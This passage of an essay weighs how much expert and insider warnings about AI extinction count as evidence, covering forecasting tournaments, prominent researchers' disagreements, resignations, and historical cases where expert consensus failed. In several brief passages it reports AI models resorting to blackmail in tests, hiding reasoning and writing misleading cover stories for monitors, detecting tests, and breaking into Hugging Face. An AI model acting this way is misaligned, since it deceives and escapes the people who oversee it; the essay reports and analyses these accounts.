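AI catastrophe meets neither condition, so a researcher's gut feeling about extinction, whether optimistic or pessimistic, deserves little weight, however long the researcher's career. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. A person can also reach a conclusion by explicit steps that others can check, as engineers did when they worked out the dangers of a reactor meltdown before one had happened. The lack of feedback makes mistakes in such an argument harder to find, but it doesn't refute the argument.

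Smaller accidents could supply some of the missing feedback. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that forecasts AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. We can observe the smaller disasters and might learn something from them about the larger ones. We would learn less if the worst disasters came about differently, for example through a system that behaved well until it was strong enough not to need to.

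### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed highly credentialed analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean if that was possible. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. He asked them questions with definite answers, such as whether a government would fall by a given date.

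The experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called nearly certain did not. They beat a group of undergraduates but not well-informed people from outside the specialty. The experts most in demand with journalists were, if anything, less accurate than the rest. Style of thinking mattered more than credentials, and people who drew on many ideas did better than people who explained everything with one idea.

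Tetlock's results are a serious problem for premise 3 when a statement predicts how societies will react to AI. They bear much less on technical claims, because his experts weren't describing machines they had built.

In a later tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, Tetlock and his colleagues identified a small group of people, most without relevant credentials, who forecast unusually well year after year. He called them superforecasters. The questions they answered were usually resolved within about a year, so their skill at predicting events decades away was unknown.

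### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a leading figure, ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers made predictions about human extinction. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Finally the organisers merged the groups, and everyone debated and forecast again.

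Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on the distant questions partly for predicting what the others would say. These rewards encouraged participants to understand the opposing view but couldn't show who was right. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median probability by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
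|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.4% |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the figures for all causes, and the AI figures for the first group come from its AI specialists. These specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of debate, with money for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. The institute then had 22 people from the two camps study AI together for longer. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and again neither side moved much. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 40% for the worried participants and 30% for the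 sceptics, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI systems achieved.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
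| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had, which is a likelihood ratio of two to four in the specialists' favour on each question. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that badly overstates the evidence for the specialists, because the same general progress in AI produced all four results.

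This could mean that the specialists understood AI better, or just that they expected their own subjects to move fast. Specialists expected cheaper green hydrogen and more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate on both. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than the simple rule that nothing would change.

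The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This supports the counting argument, since it shows that large numbers can help even on hard questions. But the median included forecasts from sceptics, whom a signed statement leaves out.

In the check, accuracy on the 38 questions showed no relation to beliefs about extinction. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Asking the best forecasters therefore cannot settle the argument until at least 2030, when the next large set of questions resolves. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

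Newer forecasts show much the same order. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures are far below Hubinger's, although he was predicting something even worse.

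AI systems now make such forecasts too. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less ordinary ones. The AI systems' record therefore has the same limitation as the superforecasters'.

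### Three winners of the same prize

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, so the prize doesn't help us decide which of them to believe about AI risk. Hinton left Google in 2023 and, as Alexander reports, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio began campaigning the same year and said that AI could be catastrophic. LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, isn't worried. The three have different interests, but many researchers with the same interests also disagree.

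Counting Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as three signatures gives very little evidence about AI risk. In the running example, Hinton's and Bengio's warnings would each multiply the odds of serious danger by 3. If LeCun's public dissent counts equally strongly the other way, it cancels one of them, and a reader who started at 10% ends at 25%. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats the three as independent, when LeCun was once a researcher in Hinton's laboratory and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs.

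LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all know how neural networks work, so their disagreement must be mostly about something else. LeCun thinks that language models understand too little about the physical world to lead to human-level intelligence, and he expects engineers to make AI designs safer step by step, as they did with jet engines. Hinton thinks that a capable system with almost any goal will have a reason to seek control, and he points out that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Bengio stresses that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable system is safe, and that some mistakes would be irreversible.

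The comparison with jet engines works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from, and a Turing Award does not qualify anyone to judge whether they are. The hacking incidents of 2026 fit both LeCun's view and Hinton's. LeCun can say that engineers found the faults and will correct them, while Hinton can say that the systems did serious things nobody had asked them to do.

Track records don't settle the matter either. Hinton expected change too soon in his prediction about radiologists, while LeCun underestimated language models. In 2022 LeCun said that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. One might have guessed the direction of each man's error from his views on the danger.

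### Pinker, Alexander and "moods with decimal points"

In the autumn of 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in public about whether such predictions deserve any weight. Neither builds AI systems. Pinker is an authority on the human mind, which is relevant to the question of what intelligence is, and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that in one version ends with AI exterminating humanity.

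On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, and Pinker declined six days later. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and said that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker persuades an audience. He repeated that most stories of AI doom are preposterous. One reason he gave was that they treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

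Alexander's answer on 6 October began with Pinker's track record. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether larger language models would stop making elementary mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalled that he had expected the models to improve and Pinker had not, and that GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that progress would be exponential. An unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander added that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, which suggests that machine intelligence is general enough to compare.

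These failures are a good reason to discount Pinker's opinion about what the next models will be able to do, but a weaker reason to believe in doom. Pinker also argues that a machine dependent on human-run power stations would have trouble killing everyone, and he could be right about that even if he is wrong about the speed of progress. The tournament's results support treating these questions separately, since accuracy about the near future was not associated with any particular view of extinction.

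In November, Pinker (2026) reported Alexander's own probabilities as between one in five and one in three in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He also noted that *AI 2027* had given 2027 as the most likely year, which was then six weeks away. But the scenario's extermination comes in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would be stronger evidence against its timeline than against its outcome. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the exchange, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such probabilities as "moods with decimal points".

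The phrase is largely fair. Forecasters earn trust when things they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and nobody can run that check on extinction. People with similar inside experience also give very different figures. Alexander reports about 50% from Paul Christiano and about 80% from Daniel Kokotajlo, both formerly of OpenAI. If Hubinger's figure was close to 10%, Kokotajlo's odds are about 36 times as high. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview, but Harford reports that he also said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

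The objection that nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of a scenario also applies to claims that the probability is tiny. Someone who calls a scenario preposterous is giving it a very low probability without saying how low. A stated number at least lets other people see how large a disagreement is and which precautions would be worth taking. How much that number counts as evidence should depend on the reasons given for it, and neither Pinker's fame nor Alexander's adds much to those reasons.

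### What a credential does show

A research credential in AI is good evidence that its holder knows the technical facts, many of which are easy to misread. For example, the evaluation group METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI agents. Davila Montenegro explains that a horizon of ten hours means the agent succeeds half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert ten hours. It doesn't mean the agent can work reliably on its own for ten hours. A specialist would notice at once if a warning confused the two.

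People at the leading laboratories also see results before anyone else, which may partly explain why company leaders came closest to predicting recent progress in Todd's comparison. Outsiders have more reason to trust a senior researcher about what AI systems will be able to do next year than about what the world will look like in twenty years.

Specialists are also better at spotting bad arguments, including those on their own side. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies had resorted to blackmail in tests set in fictional firms. A careful researcher would add, as Davila Montenegro does, that the tests deliberately left the models few harmless options, so the results can't show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. If many such researchers read a draft and signed it, the text probably has no obvious technical errors.

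A credential's assurance against technical error is worth little for the extinction statement, whose single sentence leaves hardly any room for one. It is worth more for *Pacing the Frontier*, because many of its signatories do AI research for a living, and few outsiders are better placed to judge how much of that work AI could take over.

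## Motives, costs and inside knowledge of those who sign

Premise 2 of the counting argument is that each signature reports the signatory's own considered judgement. But people also sign to help a colleague, to please an employer or to appear in distinguished company. Readers can't observe a signatory's reasons, but they can often find out what the signatory lost by signing.

### Costly signals

An endorsement is a costly signal of a belief if it is harder to make for people who don't hold the belief than for those who do. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with an example from hiring. A degree can identify able workers even if the course teaches them nothing, provided that less able students find it harder to finish. A tedious form would put off believers and non-believers about equally, so filling it in would be weak evidence of belief.

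An example with invented figures shows how much it can matter what experts stand to lose by signing. Suppose an AI expert has a 60% chance of coming to believe in a serious danger if it exists, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger exists should then start with a 24% chance that any particular expert believes in it.

| What the expert does | Chance if a believer | Chance if not | Reader's new probability that the expert believes |
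|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a free web form | 60% | 30% | 39% |
| Signs as an employee, and the employer approves | 50% | 20% | 44% |
| Signs as an employee, and the employer objects | 20% | 2% | 76% |
| Resigns with a public warning, forfeiting shares | 1% | 0.01% | 97% |

Even believers hardly ever resign in this example, so staying in the job is almost no evidence against the belief.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their employees risked little by signing it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to a CNN report carried by ABC7 New York, so signing may have been riskier at those companies. Signing posed no immediate threat to the value of anyone's shares, because the signatories asked for an option to slow down later.

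### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

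Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, though employees must stay six before they own any of their shares. He told her he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The timing is the best evidence that he meant what he wrote, since someone who only wanted attention could have waited two more months and kept the shares.

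The size of the sacrifice is less clear. Alexander says it was probably millions of dollars, but Mills gives no figure. Coxon also still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain from bad news about Anthropic, although he accused both companies. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is a clearer case, because he risked money specifically for the freedom to speak. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

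Other insiders soon supported Coxon. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements that nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, made within 72 hours. Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon with his estimate of the chance of extinction and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely extinction was but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

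These colleagues kept their jobs, and they spoke after Coxon had taken the first risk. Some may have been following the crowd. Others had probably been worried for years and now felt able to say so, which would fit Wang's remark. Either way, nine people did not independently discover a danger in three days. Hubinger's comment about the missing plan is the most informative, because it reflects badly on his employer and on the research he leads.

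Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic went public. The question is fair, because Thomas gives up nothing by making an offer that nobody can accept. But keeping his shares would not make him a hypocrite, because destroying them would not improve the chance of survival by 1%.

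### Why people build what they fear

Many readers find it hard to believe that people who fear AI would keep building it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks whether this is "some kind of death cult". The usual explanation is that someone will build the technology anyway, so the most careful companies should get there first and use their lead to make it safe. Scott Alexander wants to keep that option open, but Buterin thinks it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people building something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and ideally tell others to stop too.

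Buterin and Mowshowitz criticise what frightened employees do, and their criticism applies equally if the fear is real. The employees' explanation for staying deserves some suspicion, because it leads well-paid people to conclude that they should keep their jobs. That is a reason to doubt the explanation, but only a weak reason to doubt that they are afraid.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

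Alexander describes three versions of the charge that companies warn about AI for their own benefit, and considers all three "clearly false". The first is that the warnings are advertising, because a product powerful enough to kill everyone would seem capable of running an office. The second is that talk of extinction is a distraction, taking up space that newspapers could give to plagiarism or water use. The third is that the companies want regulatory capture, in which frightened governments write rules that only a few large companies can satisfy.

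The theory that such warnings are advertising was plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. But frightening people is a risky way to sell a product. Within a day, Senator Bernie Sanders had quoted the builders' fears and promised a bill to pause AI development. Alexander similarly says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This counts against a deliberate plan, though companies sometimes adopt bad plans, and a warning can impress investors without leading to any law. That same month, President Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX".

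Coxon suspects a different motive. At a Stanford event in November, he said that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of employees (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, the executives' statements are good evidence that their employees are worried, since the companies would otherwise have no need to appease them, but poor evidence of what the executives themselves believe.

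If warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, people who read them should worry less about those harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people shown accounts of existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also found the distraction claim largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown. Neither result shows what company leaders intended. The 2026 review also notes that extinction could still displace other subjects in funding or regulation, even if it doesn't in people's minds.

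In September 2026, Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* argued that fear of superintelligence was already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. That could be true even if every signatory were sincere. Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its content. An expensive licence would burden small rivals most, while a limit on the largest training runs would restrict the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. A reader who suspects regulatory capture should therefore look at what a statement requests before looking at who signed it.

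### Alexander's reply

Alexander's first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the AI Impacts survey, Hinton, Bengio and a series of people who resigned. He gives no comparable survey figure for company staff, so his evidence doesn't support "just as", but his argument doesn't require the two groups to be equally worried. If thousands of academics with nothing to sell see a substantial risk, the companies cannot have invented the worry to sell their products.

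Some of the outsiders do have a financial link to the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Safety groups that hope for some of this money have a stake in the companies' success. It isn't obvious whether this would lead them to exaggerate the danger to attract donors or to soften their criticism of the companies whose shares would pay for the donations.

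Alexander's second argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he said he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations could learn to cooperate. This is strong evidence that he did not make up the fear for marketing.

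Warning about a danger before having a commercial interest in it doesn't rule out that the interest will influence later judgments. A doctor might sincerely warn about sugar for ten years and then found a company that sells sweetener. If new research later found sugar harmless, she would have a reason to read it less carefully than she once would have. Amodei's position is similar in one respect, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible company, and that description would matter less if the danger turned out to be small. His interest could also affect what he concludes from the danger, such as whether his own company should keep building.

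People who already fear AI have a reason to join the companies that build it, which creates another problem for the counting argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a more safety-minded company. A commenter on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complains that the front-runners in the race are all "AI Safety companies". Self-selection could make the staff of such companies more worried than the rest of the field even if they had learned nothing on the job, as it could with researchers who choose to study AI safety.

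Testing whether inside experience itself causes alarm would require comparing what the same people thought before and after they joined. A few cases help a little. Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, not safety, so a prior fear of AI is a less obvious reason for him to be there. By contrast, Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June and backed Coxon, said that preventing such a disaster had been his "day job".

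### Interests among the sceptics

People who deny the danger have interests too. Coxon said that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, "only say things that benefit their stock price". A slowdown would certainly reduce Nvidia's sales. But Coxon is applying the corporate-interest argument to the other side, and it has the same weakness there, since a claim can be both profitable and true.

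According to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun calls any estimate of the danger a wild guess but considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He founded AMI Labs, which Alexander describes as a $3 billion AI company. Alexander's defence of Amodei also applies to LeCun, who publicly doubted language models years before he had his own company. But he was working for Meta then, so he wasn't a disinterested outsider. Steven Pinker has no AI company and is at least as dismissive, which shows that scepticism, like alarm, doesn't require a financial interest.

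Each side has also accused the other of running a campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 posts attacking advocates of AI safety. He found that much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of their advocacy. Johnston found the posts by searching for particular attacks, so his collection shows who repeated them but not what share of sceptics have such ties. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known link to the industry, and that many well-funded groups promote the warnings.

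A month later, Justin Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) made the opposite accusation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors have long paid for work on AI safety. Wang traced its links to two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. Guidelight's Page Hedley, for example, was once a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Other links are weaker, such as having an account on the movement's online forum.

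These connections help to explain who organised the letter, but not why more than a thousand employees signed it. Hedley also appears in Alexander's account, as the adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017 and who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. He is probably both part of a long-standing network, as Wang can argue, and evidence of a long-standing concern, as Alexander can argue. Friends and donors in a network can be sincere and still make the same mistakes as one another.

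### Sincerity and accuracy

Coxon and his colleagues could mean every word and still be wrong about the danger. In the invented example, a resignation raises the probability that the expert believes in the danger from 24% to 97%, but it raises the probability of the danger itself only from 10% to 24%. Even certainty about the expert's belief would raise it only to 25%, because the example assumes that experts are three times as likely to believe in the danger if it exists as if it doesn't. A signature that requires no sacrifice raises the probability of the danger to 13%, so a resignation is stronger evidence, but only because it shows that the expert is sincere. It doesn't make the expert a better judge of the danger.

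People have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out to be false. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected the world to end that October. AI researchers are more credible than Miller's followers because they have far better evidence, not because of the size of their sacrifice.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

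Insiders might still deserve extra trust because they have seen things the public hasn't. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

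Outsiders can check parts of this account. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the companies clearly have models well beyond their public ones. OpenAI has disclosed that unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Neither company disputes the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

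Readers don't know who the sources are or what jobs they do, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies. Employees who find the test results reassuring also have less reason to call a reporter. The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

A reader can give some weight to evidence they haven't seen. Suppose sources describe test results that, if the description is accurate, would multiply the odds of serious danger by 5. Someone who saw those results would raise their estimate from 10% to 36%. A reader who thinks the description has a 50% chance of being accurate, and would otherwise stay at 10%, should end up halfway between, at about 23%. More sources describing the same tests can make the description more credible, but they can't raise the reader's estimate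 above 36%.

Insiders deserve this credit more for what they have observed than for what they predict. Coxon was reporting an observation when he said that models detect when they are being tested, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. His fear for the end of the decade is a forecast. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure would do in future. His resignation is therefore strong evidence of how he judges the situation, but not of a hidden scandal. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That is also a forecast, though it comes from someone who has studied the problem for a decade.

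Insiders can make their claims easier to trust by describing a specific test and its result, which a later disclosure could confirm or contradict. Companies can also let outside investigators examine the evidence. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, including the non-profit Redwood Research. Such investigators can report on material that the public will never see, and their jobs don't depend on a rising share price. But Redwood depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Stan warns that such scrutiny increasingly relies on the fortunes of the companies under investigation.

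## Cases in which most experts were wrong

Even if the people who signed a warning know the subject, signed sincerely, had nothing to gain and made up most of their field, the counting argument still needs premise 4, that what many such experts agree on is probably true. People who make the argument from past error dispute this premise by citing cases in which most experts were wrong. One of Michael Crichton's examples was continental drift. Three other well-known reversals concern the age of the Earth, stomach ulcers and neural networks.

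| Question | What most experts held | Main dissenters | What changed minds | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do continents move? | no, especially in America | Wegener, Holmes, du Toit | magnetism of rocks and the sea floor | about 55 years |
| How old is the Earth? | about 100 million years by 1899 | Perry | radioactive dating | decades |
| What causes stomach ulcers? | too much acid | Marshall and Warren | trials of antibiotics | about 11 years |
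| Can neural networks produce useful AI? | hardly, for most of 1970 to 2012 | Hinton, LeCun, Bengio | success on large collections of data | about 40 years |

### Continental drift

In the nineteenth century, most geologists thought that mountains formed because the Earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its crust wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes three discoveries that had ruined this theory by the early twentieth century. Folding had shortened the rock layers of the Alps and the Appalachians by hundreds of miles, far more than shrinkage could explain. Gravity measurements showed that mountains float on denser material, so a continent could not collapse and become sea floor. Radioactive rocks produce heat, so geologists could no longer assume that the planet was steadily cooling.

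In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. This would explain why their edges fit together, why the same fossils occur on both sides of an ocean, and why some rocks formed in a climate unlike that of their present location.

Opposition to continental drift continued even after geologists had proposed several causes for it. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer, and the Irish geologist John Joly suggested that radioactive heat periodically melted the rock beneath them. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents of hot rock carried them along, which is close to the modern view, and many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause. Many accounts still say that geologists rejected drift because Wegener couldn't explain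 what moved the continents, but Oreskes, a historian of science, writes that "this explanation is false".

Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as united against the theory and their European colleagues as more receptive. She traces the difference to habits the Americans had formed before they heard of Wegener's theory. They believed a good scientist weighs several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have picked one and looked for support. American surveyors had predicted gravity across the country very precisely by assuming that blocks of crust differ in density and not in thickness, but moving continents would have squeezed some parts thicker. Geologists also worked out past climates by assuming that the present is a good guide to the past, and that assumption would be much less safe if continents had moved between climate zones.

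None of these habits was foolish, but a whole national profession shared them, so its members' opinions were far from independent. An outsider could have noticed this at the time by comparing America with Europe.

The most famous episode in the rejection of continental drift is a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists in New York. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes Wegener sitting there smoking while one speaker after another insulted him. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the meeting hardly mattered. Americans had already discussed drift extensively, and a 1928 volume purporting to contain the symposium's papers did far more damage. The same study attributes the final, contemptuous rejection to a concerted effort by a few people. If that is right, counting the geologists who dismissed drift in 1930 would have greatly overstated how many had judged it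 for themselves.

In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, explained the matching fossils on separate continents with narrow land bridges that had since sunk. The only evidence for the bridges was the fossils, but the idea satisfied most of their colleagues. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough case for continental drift in 1937, but it had little effect in North America.

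New evidence reopened the question in the 1950s. Some rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from the time they formed, and British geophysicists found that the magnetism of rocks from India and Australia could be explained only if the continents had moved. The sea floor then provided a sharp test. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, while the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the floor should have parallel stripes of alternating magnetism. The US Navy had paid for surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, and by 1966 scientists had found the stripes in the data. Within a few years, almost everyone in the profession had changed their mind, decades after Wegener's death in 1930.

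### Lord Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Early nineteenth-century geologists put no limit on the Earth's age. In 1867 the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay told the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, that he would accept ten billion years for the Earth's history. Kelvin thought this contradicted the laws of physics, because the Earth and the Sun hold only a finite amount of energy and are losing it.

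Kelvin imagined the Earth as a ball of uniformly hot rock that began to cool from the outside. The cooled layer thickens with time, so the temperature rises less and less steeply with depth. Anyone who measures how fast it rises today can therefore calculate when the cooling began:

age = T² ÷ (π × κ × G²).

Here T is the original temperature, G is the rise in temperature with depth, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T as 3,900°C, G as 36°C per kilometre and κ as about 37 square metres a year, which gives an age of 100 million years. Halving G quadruples the calculated age. Kelvin allowed for uncertainty by giving a range of 24 million to 400 million years, though he later settled on about 20 million.

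He also calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years, and the agreement between the two results must have reassured him. Both were badly wrong, for unrelated reasons. The estimate for the Sun was wrong because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion.

Most geologists at first ignored Kelvin because he argued as a physicist. In 1868 he lost patience and publicly demanded "a great reform in geological speculation" (Burchfield, 1975, *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*). The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley replied for the geologists the next year but could not rebut Kelvin's physics. Geologists then began making estimates from the thickness of sediments and the salt in the sea. By 1899 most of them favoured 100 million years, although individual estimates ranged from 3 million to 2 billion (Lewis, 2000, *A history of birthday surprises for geologists*).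 They had accepted Kelvin's earlier figure but resisted his later one of 20 million.

Much of this agreement probably came from Kelvin's authority, although it looks like separate methods converging. Burchfield finds that very few scientists worked on the question, that nearly all of them were British, and that American geologists took their figures from British colleagues. Mark Twain made fun of this deference at the time, writing that since Kelvin was the highest authority in science, "I think we must yield to him and accept his view".

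The engineer John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, found the real mistake in 1894. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter tell his story in *American Scientist* (2007). Perry tried to persuade Kelvin privately, failed, and published his argument in *Nature* in 1895. He accepted Kelvin's mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the deep Earth as slowly as through rock at the surface. If the interior flows, it keeps carrying heat up from below, so the temperature near the surface can still rise steeply with depth after billions of years. Assuming a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over such an interior, Perry calculated that the Earth could be 2 or 3 billion years old.

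Kelvin had good reason to reject this, because studies of tides showed that the Earth is as rigid as steel. Perry answered that a material can be rigid for a day and still flow over millions of years. One of Kelvin's favourite demonstrations showed this behaviour, with bullets sinking through a layer of shoemaker's wax over a year, but neither he nor anyone else of influence saw the connection. Biologists, who wanted more time for evolution, welcomed Perry's conclusion but admitted that they couldn't follow his argument. Perry revered Kelvin and soon let the matter drop.

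Physicists discovered in 1903 that radioactive decay produces heat, and Ernest Rutherford announced the next year that this removed Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age. The American Scientist article shows that the extra heat hardly changes Kelvin's calculation, because in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface only from about the outermost 100 kilometres. Most geologists still accept Rutherford's explanation. Radioactivity mattered instead because it let scientists date rocks. *The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century* describes how radioactive dating produced ages of a few billion years, which some geologists resisted, and then the modern figure of 4.5 billion in 1953. That is 45 times the geologists' estimate of 1899 and 225 times Kelvin's.

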